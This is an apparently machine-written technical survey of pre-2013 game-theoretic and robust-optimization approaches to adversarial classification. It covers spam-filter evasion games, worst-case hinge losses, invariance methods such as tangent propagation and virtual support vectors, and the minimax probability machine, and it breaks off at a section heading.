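# Game-theoretic and robust-optimization models of adversarial learning before 2013

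## The problem: a classifier whose opponent changes the data

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with opponents who change the data a system works on. The standard example is the email spam filter, which is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a class, here spam or legitimate mail. Engineers train the filter on messages with known labels and then use it on new ones. Spammers notice which of their messages no longer arrive and rewrite them.

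Between the early 1990s and 2012, researchers developed mathematical models of this situation and of less hostile ones, such as a sensor that fails after the classifier is in use. In these models, a learner chooses the classifier's parameters and an adversary changes the data. When the adversary is only the worst case within stated limits, the model belongs to robust optimization, which seeks decisions that hold up under every value an uncertain quantity might take. The model is a game in the full sense when the adversary has its own goals and costs. Several of the papers on such games use the term "data generator" for a single player that represents all senders of mail, including honest ones.

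### Why spam breaks the usual assumption

Suppose messages x with labels y come from a probability distribution p. The goal is a small average loss over all future messages, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The learner cannot compute this average, so it minimizes the average loss over the training messages instead. This makes sense if future messages also follow p, because a large training sample then resembles them.

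Most learning algorithms assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) starts from the fact that spam senders violate this assumption. In its model, the sender turns the training distribution into a different test distribution and chooses the transformation with the filter in mind. The paper also gives the example of credit card fraudsters, who adjust the amounts they charge per transaction and per day, and the types of business they charge from, to avoid setting off an alarm.

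Early filters often used naive Bayes, a method that estimates how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the evidence as if words occurred independently. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that such filters did well at first, until spammers learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. Engineers then patched the filters by hand, and spammers found new tricks. Learning methods already existed for "concept drift", meaning data whose distribution changes over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these do not solve the problem, because they do not let the change depend on the classifier. Last month's messages are a fair guide to next month's if people's email habits merely drift, but if spammers respond to the filter, installing a better one makes those messages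 out of date.

### Linear classifiers, margins and the hinge loss

Much of the early work concerns linear classifiers, which are convenient to study and also used in practice. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) gives the widely used filter SpamAssassin as an example. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each feature value times its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1.

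Suppose a filter labels spam as +1, and each feature records whether a particular word occurs. The weights are +3 for "prize", +2 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −3 for "minutes", with b = −1. A message containing "prize" and "winner" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "minutes", the score falls to −1 and the same offer reaches the inbox.

The margin of a labelled example is its true label times its score, y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Margins of 4, 0.5 and −1 give losses of 0, 0.5 and 2.

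A support vector machine, or SVM, chooses w and b by minimizing

R(w) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and R is a regularizer, a penalty on the size of the weights (half their squared length is a common choice). Minimizing the training loss alone can lead to overfitting, in which the classifier matches accidents of the sample and does badly on new data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, date the method to 1992, with roots in work by Vapnik and others in the 1960s. They also give the usual explanation of the regularizer, which is that it limits the complexity of the classifier and so keeps test error close to training error. Nothing in that explanation mentions an opponent.

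### A game with two features

Order of play matters a great deal once there is an opponent, as a small game can show. Suppose either of two features, A and B, is enough on its own to tell spam from legitimate mail. The learner relies on one feature, and the adversary deletes one. The learner loses 1 if its feature is deleted and 0 otherwise. The adversary gains whatever the learner loses, so the game is zero-sum.

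| Learner's loss | Adversary deletes A | Adversary deletes B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner relies on A | 1 | 0 |
| Learner relies on B | 0 | 1 |

If the learner commits first to one of the two features and the adversary sees the choice, the adversary deletes that feature and the learner loses 1. The learner then faces a min-max problem, in which it picks the feature (the outer minimization) with the smallest worst-case loss (the inner maximization). Here the worst-case loss is 1 for both features. If the adversary must commit first, the learner uses the remaining feature and loses 0.

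When the two move at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game. If the learner relies on A and the adversary deletes A, the learner wants to switch to B, then the adversary wants to delete B, and the cycle continues. An equilibrium exists only if the players may randomize. Suppose the learner relies on A with probability p and the adversary deletes A with probability q. The expected loss is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). At p = 1/2 this equals 1/2 whatever q is, and at q = 1/2 it equals 1/2 whatever p is, so p = q = 1/2 is an equilibrium with an expected loss of 1/2. A learner who announces this probability in advance, but not the resulting choice, still loses only 1/2 on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every zero-sum game with finitely many options,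 a player who moves second gains no advantage from seeing the opponent's optimal probabilities but not the resulting choice.

However, a filter that applies the same weights to every message does not randomize, and a spammer can send it trial messages until one gets through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore model the learner as a leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits first, anticipating that the follower will observe its choice and make its own best response. Finding such an equilibrium requires solving a bilevel problem, an optimization problem whose constraints include another optimization problem, in this case the follower's. In the deletion game with fixed choices, the learner's loss is 1 if the learner leads and 0 if the adversary leads. Brückner and Scheffer find it counterintuitive for the adversary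 to lead, since it would have to disclose its changes before the learner picks a model.

In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is also the most harmful one, so the Stackelberg problem in which the learner moves first is the same as the min-max problem. The two can differ when the adversary incurs a penalty for changing the data. Suppose a successful deletion is worth 1 to the adversary, deleting A carries a penalty of 0.2, deleting B carries a penalty of 1.5, and the adversary may delete neither. A learner that moves first should then rely on B. The adversary would lose more by deleting B than it would gain, so it does nothing and the learner loses 0. A learner that assumes the worst regardless of the penalties expects to lose 1 whether it relies on A or B, so it has no reason to prefer B.

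Real spammers have such costs. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so far that it no longer helps sell the product. Brückner and colleagues add that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal, and they call the min-max assumption overly pessimistic in such cases. Without that assumption, the learner needs to know the adversary's costs to predict what the adversary will do. In the simultaneous game, it also matters that there is only one equilibrium, because two players who aim at different equilibria may both do arbitrarily badly.

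### Assuming the worst

The min-max rule is older than machine learning. *Abraham Wald* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, credits the mathematical statistician Wald with introducing the minimization of maximum risk into statistical decision-making in 1939, and notes a disagreement over how much he owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. The tie to games became explicit in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), where Wald proved theorems about two-person zero-sum games and applied them to statistical decisions. The theorems helped show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

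In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich informally describes the maximin rule as assuming the worst in the face of uncertainty, and says it is dominant in modern robust optimization. The rule ranks options by their worst payoff and assigns no probabilities to the possible cases. In one of his examples, the rule selects an option with payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9 in five scenarios over one with payoffs of 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5, because its worst payoff is 4 rather than 3, even though the rejected option has the higher payoff in three of the five scenarios.

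For a classifier, the scenarios are changes to the inputs, whether accidental or deliberate. The learner fixes the set of changes to guard against, called the uncertainty set, and minimizes the loss under the most harmful change in it. Some later models estimate this set from data. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* treats an evasion attack as a form of noise added to the original input, which allows results from robust optimization to be applied to security.

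### How far a bounded change can move a linear score

For a linear classifier the inner maximization has an exact solution. Take an example with margin m = y(w·x + b), and let the adversary replace x by x + d, where the size of d, in some norm, is at most r. The new margin is

y(w·(x + d) + b) = m + y(w·d).

Only the last term depends on the adversary, who wants it as negative as possible. The largest value that w·u can take over all changes u of size at most 1 is by definition the dual norm of w, written D(w) here. A change of size r can do r times as much. If d is an allowed change then so is −d, which means that the adversary can always push in the harmful direction, whichever label the example has. Hence

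worst-case margin = m − r·D(w).

The dual norm depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If it applies to each coordinate separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

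Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the point x = (1, 1) has label +1, so its margin is 3 + 4 = 7. An adversary that can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 can reduce the margin to 7 − 5 = 2, because the Euclidean length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. It does this by moving x by (−0.6, −0.8), in the direction opposite to w, to (0.4, 0.2). If it can instead change each coordinate by up to 1, it moves x to (0, 0), which has margin 7 − (3 + 4) = 0 and lies on the boundary between the classes. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, it does best to lower the second coordinate by 1, which leaves a margin of 7 − 4 = 3.

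If a loss never increases as the margin rises, it is largest where the margin is smallest. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore max(0, 1 − m + r·D(w)), and the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimization. The same substitution works when each training example has its own limit r. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) builds fast solvers from this identity. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses the version for per-coordinate changes, where D(w) is the sum of absolute weights, to study which classifier gradient descent converges to.

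The formula also links small weights to robustness. Suppose a linear classifier gets every training example right, and scale w and b so that the smallest margin is 1. Every example then stays correctly classified under any change smaller than 1/D(w), so the classifier with the smallest dual norm tolerates the largest change. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates this equivalence from the robust optimization literature. With the Euclidean norm, the most tolerant classifier is the SVM for separable data, which minimizes the length of w under the same condition. The SVM's designers wanted good predictions on new data, but their method also maximizes tolerance to Euclidean changes of the training points.

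The formula is a crude model of spam. It treats changes to a message as small movements in some direction, but inserting a word is a discrete step. It also adds a penalty for changes to legitimate messages, which nobody has a motive to make. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary can alter only spam.

### Neighbouring problems

All of this concerns test-time manipulation, in which the adversary changes inputs after the learner has trained the classifier. In poisoning, a different attack, the adversary tampers with the training data so that the learner fits a bad classifier, for instance by sending mail meant to end up in the training collection. The two are easy to confuse because a min-max objective perturbs training examples even when the adversary will change only future inputs. The perturbed examples stand in for those inputs. Brückner and colleagues warn that their transformed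 training sample is not test data. Xu and colleagues use one formula for both training-time and test-time perturbations. They introduce the disturbance as added to the observed training samples, and elsewhere treat the test samples as perturbed copies of the training samples, with spammers among their examples.

Robust optimization also differs from robust statistics, an older field. Robust statistics measures how much a given method's result shifts when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. One of its tools, the influence function, measures the effect of an infinitesimal amount of contamination. Xu and colleagues describe robust optimization as constructive, meaning that it turns a given method into a robust one. A classifier can do well by the statistical standard and still be easy to evade. Christmann and Steinwart showed in 2004 that SVMs, among other methods, have a finite influence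 function, so a tiny amount of bad training data has a limited effect on the resulting classifier. But the spammer who adds "meeting" and "minutes" to a message lowers its score from 4 to −1 without changing the training data or the weights.

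## Building known invariances into a classifier, 1992 to 2007

A handwritten 3 is still a 3 if the writer shifts it slightly to the left or tilts it a little, but a classifier has no such rule built in. It receives the image as a list of pixel values, and moving the digit by one pixel changes many of them. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a thick, slanted 9 that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9. The problem mattered in practice because postal sorting centers wanted machines to read addresses in real time, the application described in the patent *Training System for Neural Networks* (Denker, LeCun and colleagues, 1996).

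An invariance is a change to the input that does not affect the correct label. In handwriting recognition, the input varies without anyone trying to fool the classifier, so there is no opponent in the usual sense. But the learner's task is much the same as in spam filtering, because it must correctly classify altered versions of its training examples.

The obvious way to make a classifier invariant to shifts and rotations is to add shifted and rotated copies of the examples to the training set. In *Tangent Prop* (1992), Simard, Le Cun and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Someone has to choose the size of the distortions and the number of copies. Training is also slow, because the copies closely resemble the originals and each adds little information.

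### Penalizing the slope along a transformation

Their alternative, tangent propagation, adds no copies. Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by an angle α. As α varies, the rotated images trace a curve in the space of pixel values. The tangent vector t gives the curve's direction at x. To compute t, one rotates x by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle, with some smoothing so that pixel values change gradually. For small α, the image x + αt is close to s(α, x).

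If the classifier's output is G(x), its slope along the curve is the derivative of G(s(α, x)) with respect to α at α = 0. This slope should be zero, since a slight rotation should not affect the answer. The method therefore adds a regularizer to the training loss:

μ Σᵢ (slope at xᵢ)²,

where μ sets how much invariance counts relative to fitting the labels. For a linear score, the slope is w·t. With weights (3, 4), a transformation with tangent vector (4, −3) has slope 12 − 12 = 0 and incurs no penalty, whereas one with tangent vector (1, 0) has slope 3 and incurs a penalty of 9μ. In a neural network, computing the slope takes one extra forward pass through a linearized copy of the network. Slopes also add up, so a network with zero slope for horizontal and vertical shifts has zero slope for small diagonal ones too.

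Simard and colleagues tested tangent propagation on 480 handwritten digits, using 10 to 320 of them for training and 160 for testing. They plot lower test errors for tangent propagation than for ordinary training, but give no error rates. In a second experiment, a small network with a single input had to learn a function that is flat around three points. Tangent propagation converged after 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 for training with added copies. Each pass also took less computation, so tangent propagation was about ten times faster overall. This was a toy problem, and six years later Simard and colleagues wrote that few experiments had been done with the method.

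The penalty controls the output only very close to each training image. This is partly an advantage, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, but a small slope at x does not guarantee the right answer after a rotation of ten degrees. The method also needs transformations that have a derivative, and some do not, such as mirroring an image or inserting a word into an email.

### Copying only the examples near the boundary

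The solution of a support vector machine depends only on its support vectors, the training examples that lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it, so retraining on those examples alone gives the same classifier. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, therefore made transformed copies of only the support vectors, which took less computation than using transformed copies of every training example.

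The procedure first trains an SVM in the ordinary way and collects its support vectors. It then applies the chosen transformations to them, which produces "virtual support vectors", and trains a new SVM on the result. This works for any transformation that a program can carry out, including those without a derivative.

Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, applied this method to MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They moved each support vector by one pixel in each of four directions. The test error fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, but training took about twice as long. The number of support vectors also roughly doubled, from 3,053 to 6,978 for the digit 8, so classification took about twice as long too. The best neural network at the time had an error of 0.7%. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002), in *Training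 invariant support vector machines*, reported the lowest test error yet published on MNIST, with faster training than earlier SVM methods.

Penalizing the slope remained a competing approach. Chapelle and Scholkopf built invariance into SVMs with nonlinear kernels in *Incorporating Invariances in Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*. A kernel is a function that lets an SVM draw curved boundaries by computing a linear score in a much larger set of features. On a digit recognition task, their method did better than virtual support vectors.

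### Covering a whole curve of inputs

A finite set of transformed copies cannot cover every possible transformation. For example, if the copies are rotated by −10 and +10 degrees, the training set has none rotated by 6 degrees. In *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines* (2003), Graepel and Herbrich replaced each training example with the whole curve of its transformed versions and required the classifier to label every point on the curve correctly. This imposes infinitely many constraints per example, one for each value of the transformation parameter θ.

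They made the problem manageable by approximating the curve with a polynomial in θ, using a Taylor expansion. For a linear classifier, the margin along the curve is then also a polynomial. In the quadratic case, the requirement that the margin be at least 1 everywhere reads

a + bθ + cθ² ≥ 0 for all θ,

where a is the margin of the original image minus 1, and a, b and c all depend linearly on the weights (apart from the constant −1). This holds exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and 4ac ≥ b². Equivalently, the 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on its diagonal and b/2 in the other two places must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. One matrix condition thus replaces infinitely many constraints. Polynomials of higher even degree lead to larger matrices in the same way, and optimization under such conditions is called semidefinite programming.

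Suppose the original image has margin 2, so a = 1, and let c = 1. If b = 2, the smallest margin on the curve is exactly 1, at θ = −1, and the condition holds. If b = 3, the margin falls to −0.25 at θ = −1.5, so the classifier gets that transformed image wrong even though it classifies the original correctly with a margin of 2.

Each example on the margin contributes to the solution through the point on its curve where the margin is smallest. Graepel and Herbrich call these points "truly virtual" support vectors because the algorithm finds them rather than receiving them as input. Finding them is an inner minimization of the margin, which for the hinge loss is the inner maximization of a min-max problem.

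Graepel and Herbrich used 16 × 16 images of digits from the US Postal Service. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they trained on 50 sets of 20 images and tested on sets of 250, rotating one class by −10 degrees and the other by +10. Their method clearly beat an ordinary SVM. It did slightly better than virtual support vectors, though they acknowledge that this could be due to how that method selects examples to transform. As in the tangent propagation paper, the errors on digits appear only in plots.

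Graepel and Herbrich expected the method to scale to between 100,000 and a million examples, but did not show it. *Semi-Definite Programming by Perceptron Learning* (Graepel, Herbrich and colleagues, 2003) describes a simpler solver, which worked but could not compete with existing ones. The guarantee covers only the polynomial, which may differ more from the true rotated images as θ grows. To limit this, they restricted θ to a segment, which doubled the polynomial's degree.

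### Convex learning with invariances

In *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), Teo, Globerson and colleagues dropped the requirement that the transformations have a particular mathematical form. Their method needs only a procedure that finds the most harmful transformation. They considered spam as well as images, with examples such as "Viagra" rewritten as "V1agra". They also noted that an invariance holds only within limits, since one substitution and one insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

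Let S be the set of allowed transformations. The classifier gives each possible label y′ a score f(x, y′) and predicts the label with the highest score. Predicting y′ when the truth is y, after transformation s, costs Δ(y, y′, s). The loss of a training example is

l(x, y, f) = sup over s in S and all y′ of [Γ(y, y′)(f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)) + Δ(y, y′, s)].

The supremum is the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. The difference in brackets is how much a label y′ outscores the true label on the transformed input, and Γ is a nonnegative weight.

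With two classes, Γ = 1, a cost of 1 for every error and a suitably scaled linear score, the formula reduces to

max(0, 1 − smallest margin of s(x) over all s in S).

This is the worst-case hinge loss again, with a list or family of transformations in place of a ball of radius r around x.

The loss is at least as large as the worst cost the classifier incurs. Under the transformation that produces this cost, the predicted label scores at least as high as the true one, so the first term is nonnegative and the total is at least Δ.

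Because Δ may depend on s, it can be set lower for extreme transformations. An overexposed photograph may be almost impossible to label, so a mistake on it should count for less. Suppose a small shift leaves a margin of 0.6 with Δ = 1, and a large shift leaves a margin of 0.1 with Δ = 0.3. They contribute 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the small shift determines the loss. If Δ were 1 for both, the large shift would determine it, with 0.9. Lowering Δ does not change the difference in scores, however, so a large shift with a margin of −2 would still contribute 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. A 6 turned upside down could therefore dominate training even with a small Δ, and it is safer to leave such transformations out of S.

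### Why the problem stays convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor solution. The loss can remain convex even though rotating an image is a highly nonlinear operation on its pixels.

The supremum is convex in the weights whatever S, Γ and Δ are, because the transformation acts on the input and not on the weights. For fixed s and y′, the transformed input s(x) is just another input, and its scores are linear in the weights, so the expression in square brackets is linear in the weights plus a constant. The supremum of any collection of such functions is convex. The argument requires scores that are linear in the weights, as in SVMs with or without kernels, so it does not carry over to the later training of neural networks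 on perturbed inputs.

### Searching for the most violated transformation

If S is infinite, no solver can write down all the constraints. Teo and colleagues adapt a method that keeps a short list of constraints for each training example and extends it only when necessary:

1. Start with empty lists and all weights at zero.
2. For each example, find the pair of transformation and label with the largest value in the loss formula under the current weights.
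3. If this value exceeds the largest value on the example's list by more than a tolerance ε, add the pair to the list and optimize the weights again over all listed pairs.
4. Stop when a full pass through the data adds nothing.

The number of steps grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², and they state that a finer analysis improves this bound to 1/ε. They also give an online version, which takes one example at a time, finds its worst transformation and moves the weights a small step to reduce the loss on the transformed example.

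Several earlier methods correspond to particular choices of S. Polynomial curves give the problem of Graepel and Herbrich, and ellipsoids around each point give an earlier method for missing and uncertain data. Setting some features to zero gives a method for handling deleted features. Teo and colleagues also count virtual support vectors as a special case, but only loosely, because it is unclear what objective that procedure minimizes. They do not list tangent propagation, which penalizes any slope at a training example, even if that example has a large margin. The worst-case loss ignores a change in the score as long as the margin stays large enough.

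### Results on digits and spam

In digit experiments, Teo and colleagues used 20 transformations of MNIST images: one-pixel shifts in four directions, two-pixel shifts in eight directions, rotations by 10 degrees either way, and small changes of scale and slant. They trained on only 10 to 50 images per digit, where knowledge of invariances should help most, and tested on the standard test set. They compared their method with an ordinary SVM and with an SVM trained on the original images plus all their transformed copies.

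Both methods that used the transformations had clearly lower error than the ordinary SVM. The paper gives the error rates only in a plot, and it does not claim that training on the worst transformation was more accurate than training on all copies. It does report that training on the worst transformation produced about half as many support vectors. The experiments weighted all errors equally, so they did not test the discount.

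In the spam experiment, the adversary could multiply the counts of up to ten words in a message by any factor between 0.5 and 8. Teo and colleagues trained on 4,000 emails and tested on 7,500, using data from a 2006 public competition, and chose the settings on separate data.

| Training loss | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% |
| Worst deletion of up to 14 words | 81.73% | 87.79% |
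| Worst rescaling of up to 10 words | 83.71% | 89.14% |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the filter ranks a random spam message above a random legitimate one. A gain of nine percentage points in accuracy is large, but the test emails were fixed, so no spammer had responded to the new filter. Rescaling also leaves a count of zero at zero, so the model cannot represent a spammer who inserts a word the message did not contain. Teo and colleagues nevertheless list inserting common words as one of the tricks to defend against.

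### A fixed list or the worst case

The two approaches minimize different losses. Suppose three copies of an image have hinge losses of 0, 0 and 1.5. Training on all copies uses their average, 0.5, or their sum. Training on the worst copy uses 1.5, regardless of how many harmless copies there are. If some classifier gives every copy a margin of at least 1, the two approaches are equivalent for a hard-margin SVM because they impose the same constraints. When errors are unavoidable, a worst-case learner concentrates on the most damaging transformation, even if that transformation changes the label and was put into S by mistake.

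Adding 20 transformed copies of each image to a training set of 500 increases it to 10,500. The worst-case solver may have to examine as many candidates in every pass, but it stores only the necessary ones. Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, showed that large lists of transformations are possible by training an SVM on 8.1 million deformed MNIST digits with a single processor. Their program generated the images as needed and selected which to learn from, but still used 6.5 gigabytes of memory to store kernel values.

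Listing every possible change is impractical for spam, because a message with 200 different words offers more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them. Finding the worst choice is still easy for a linear filter, because each word contributes separately to the score. The program computes how much damage rescaling each word can do, sorts the words and takes the ten most damaging.

Often there is no such shortcut, and the search may miss the worst transformation. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, analyzed this problem for the type of solver that Teo and colleagues adapted. Their paper concerns searches over complicated labels, but the results carry over because the solver treats a transformation and a label as a single label. If the search examines only some of the candidates, as a greedy search does, the solver still stops after a limited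 number of steps. However, it may miss some violated constraints, so the true worst-case loss can be higher than the loss it computes. If the search always comes within a known factor of the best value, one can bound the shortfall.

The alternative is to search a larger set that is easier to handle and contains all the real candidates. The solver then satisfies every original constraint to within the tolerance, but it may also guard against changes that cannot occur and so choose a worse classifier than necessary. Finley and Joachims found this approach preferable to greedy search in their experiments on assigning several labels to one item. Graepel and Herbrich's method is also overly cautious when it handles several transformations at once, such as rotation combined with scaling. Its matrix condition is then sufficient but no longer necessary, so it can rule out weights that correctly classify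 every point on the approximated surface.

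## Robust optimization reaches classification, 1997 to 2006

Unlike the rotation of a digit, measurement errors follow no known rule. An instrument's readings may be off by up to 5% in either direction, and a medical record may lack a test result. In the late 1990s, researchers in robust optimization developed general methods for problems with unreliable data, with errors rather than an opponent in mind.

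El Ghaoui's *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (2002) describes uncertain data as "unknown-but-bounded", meaning that the true values lie somewhere in a known uncertainty set. The solution must satisfy its constraints for every value in that set. Later work on classification, including that of Xu and colleagues, builds on El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1997 paper on least squares and on Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's papers on convex problems in general (1998) and linear programs with uncertain data (2000).

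### Least squares with errors in the data

Least squares looks for weights w that make Xw close to y, where each row of the matrix X holds the measurements for one observation and y holds the values to predict. It minimizes the length of the residual, ‖Xw − y‖. Suppose that X and y both contain errors, and that the squares of all these errors add up to at most ρ². The largest possible residual is then

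‖Xw − y‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1).

This is because the errors in X and y, placed side by side in one matrix, change the residual by that matrix times the vector (w, −1). The vector has length √(‖w‖² + 1), so the change has length at most ρ√(‖w‖² + 1). In the worst case, the change points in the same direction as the existing residual.

Under ordinary least squares, a fit with a residual of 1 and weights of length 10 is better than one with a residual of 2 and weights of length 1. But large weights magnify errors in the measurements. With ρ = 0.2, the worst-case residuals are about 3.0 and 2.3, so the second fit is better under robust least squares.

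The robust version of a convex problem is still convex, but some uncertainty sets make it too hard to solve. Ellipsoids are a convenient choice. Each constraint in a linear program limits a weighted sum of the unknowns. If the weights can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid, the constraint gains one term, the length of a vector that depends linearly on the unknowns. A problem with a linear objective and constraints of this form is a second-order cone program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Most of the robust classifiers of the following years led to such programs.

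### The minimax probability machine

*Minimax Probability Machine*, by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, applied worst-case reasoning to the distribution of each class instead of to individual measurements. The method takes the mean and covariance matrix of each class as known and assumes nothing else about the distributions. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature and a measure of how each pair of features varies together. The method chooses the linear classifier with the smallest worst-case probability of error over all pairs of distributions with these means and covariances.

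The method needs a bound on how often a random quantity can be far from its mean. Let Z have mean 0 and variance 1. For a normal distribution, Z is at least 2 with a probability of about 2.3%. For an arbitrary distribution and any d > 0,

Pr(Z ≥ d) ≤ 1/(1 + d²),

which is 20% for d = 2. The proof is short. If Z ≥ d, then (Z + 1/d)² is at least (d + 1/d)². The average of (Z + 1/d)² is 1 + 1/d², and a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. The result of this division is 1/(1 + d²). The bound is also exact, because a distribution with Z = d with probability 1/(1 + d²) and Z = −1/d otherwise has mean 0 and variance 1.

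Now let class +1 have mean m₊ and covariance matrix Σ₊, and let class −1 have mean m₋ and covariance matrix Σ₋. The score w·x + b of a random member of class +1 has mean w·m₊ + b and standard deviation s₊ = √(wᵀΣ₊w), and the same holds for class −1 with s₋ = √(wᵀΣ₋w). Suppose the mean score of each class is at least k standard deviations on the correct side of zero:

w·m₊ + b ≥ k s₊ and −(w·m₋ + b) ≥ k s₋.

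Then neither class can have an error probability above 1/(1 + k²), so the learner looks for the largest possible k. Adding the two conditions removes b and gives w·(m₊ − m₋) ≥ k(s₊ + s₋). Multiplying w and b by a positive constant does not change the classifier, so one can set the left side to 1. The largest k is then 1/(s₊ + s₋), and the problem becomes

minimize s₊ + s₋ subject to w·(m₊ − m₋) = 1.

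Both s₊ and s₋ are lengths of vectors that depend linearly on w, so this is a second-order cone program. Both original conditions hold with equality at the optimum, so either one can be solved for b. Lanckriet and colleagues say the method takes about as much computation as a support vector machine.

With a single feature, the classifier is a threshold t. Suppose class −1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class +1 has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The threshold is t standard deviations from the first mean and (6 − t)/2 from the second. These distances are equal at t = 2, where k = 2 and the worst-case error of each class is 20%. At the midpoint between the means, t = 3, the worst-case error would be 10% for class −1 but 31% for class +1. If a point on the threshold counts as an error, class −1 can reach the 20% error by having the value 2 with probability 1/5 and the value −0.5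 with probability 4/5.

The solution also has a geometric interpretation. Each mean is surrounded by an interval of points within k standard deviations, and k grows from zero until the two intervals touch. In the example, the intervals run from −k to k and from 6 − 2k to 6 + 2k, so they first touch when k = 2, at the threshold. With several features, the intervals become ellipsoids, which are longer in the directions in which a class varies more. The classifier's boundary is the line or plane that touches both ellipsoids at the point where they first meet. In a two-dimensional example from El Ghaoui, the ellipsoids meet when k = 2.87, which guarantees an error of at most about 11%.

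Lanckriet and colleagues show that if both classes are normally distributed, maximizing the lower of the two classes' accuracies leads to the same boundary. The much smaller tail probability of the normal distribution replaces the bound 1/(1 + k²), but the best k and w stay the same. Dropping the normal assumption therefore weakens the guarantee without making the classifier more cautious.

### Guarantees and accuracy on five data sets

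Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on one artificial problem, Twonorm, and four standard data sets. They trained on 90% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. In the table, the guarantee is 1 − 1/(1 + k²), the lowest accuracy that the estimated means and covariances allow. MPM stands for minimax probability machine.

| Data set | Guarantee, linear MPM | Accuracy, linear MPM | Accuracy, linear SVM | Guarantee, Gaussian-kernel MPM | Accuracy, Gaussian-kernel MPM | Accuracy, Gaussian-kernel SVM |
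| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 33.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 86.7% |

The method was about as accurate as the support vector machine, with each ahead on some data sets. The guarantee held in every case, but it was often too weak to be useful. On the diabetes data the guaranteed accuracy was 31.2%, whereas tossing a coin would classify half of each class correctly. The corresponding k is about 0.67, which under a normal distribution would give an accuracy of 75%, close to the actual 73.8%. But assuming a normal distribution would have been badly wrong on the sonar data, where it gives 90% for the linear classifier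 and the actual accuracy was 75.1%.

The guarantee also depends on the true means and covariances, but the learner has only estimates from the training data. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) therefore extends the method to allow for errors in these estimates. In the version El Ghaoui presents, the true mean lies within ν standard deviations of the estimated mean, in the sense of the ellipsoids above, and the true covariance matrix differs from the estimate by at most ρ in norm. The learner adds ρ to every diagonal entry of the estimated covariance matrix and solves the original problem. The error bound then becomes 1/(1 + (k − ν)²), or 1 if ν exceeds k.

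Errors in the means thus do not move the boundary, but they can make the guarantee useless. If ν = 1.87 in the example with k = 2.87, the bound on the error rises from 11% to 50%.

### Intervals and other bounded errors

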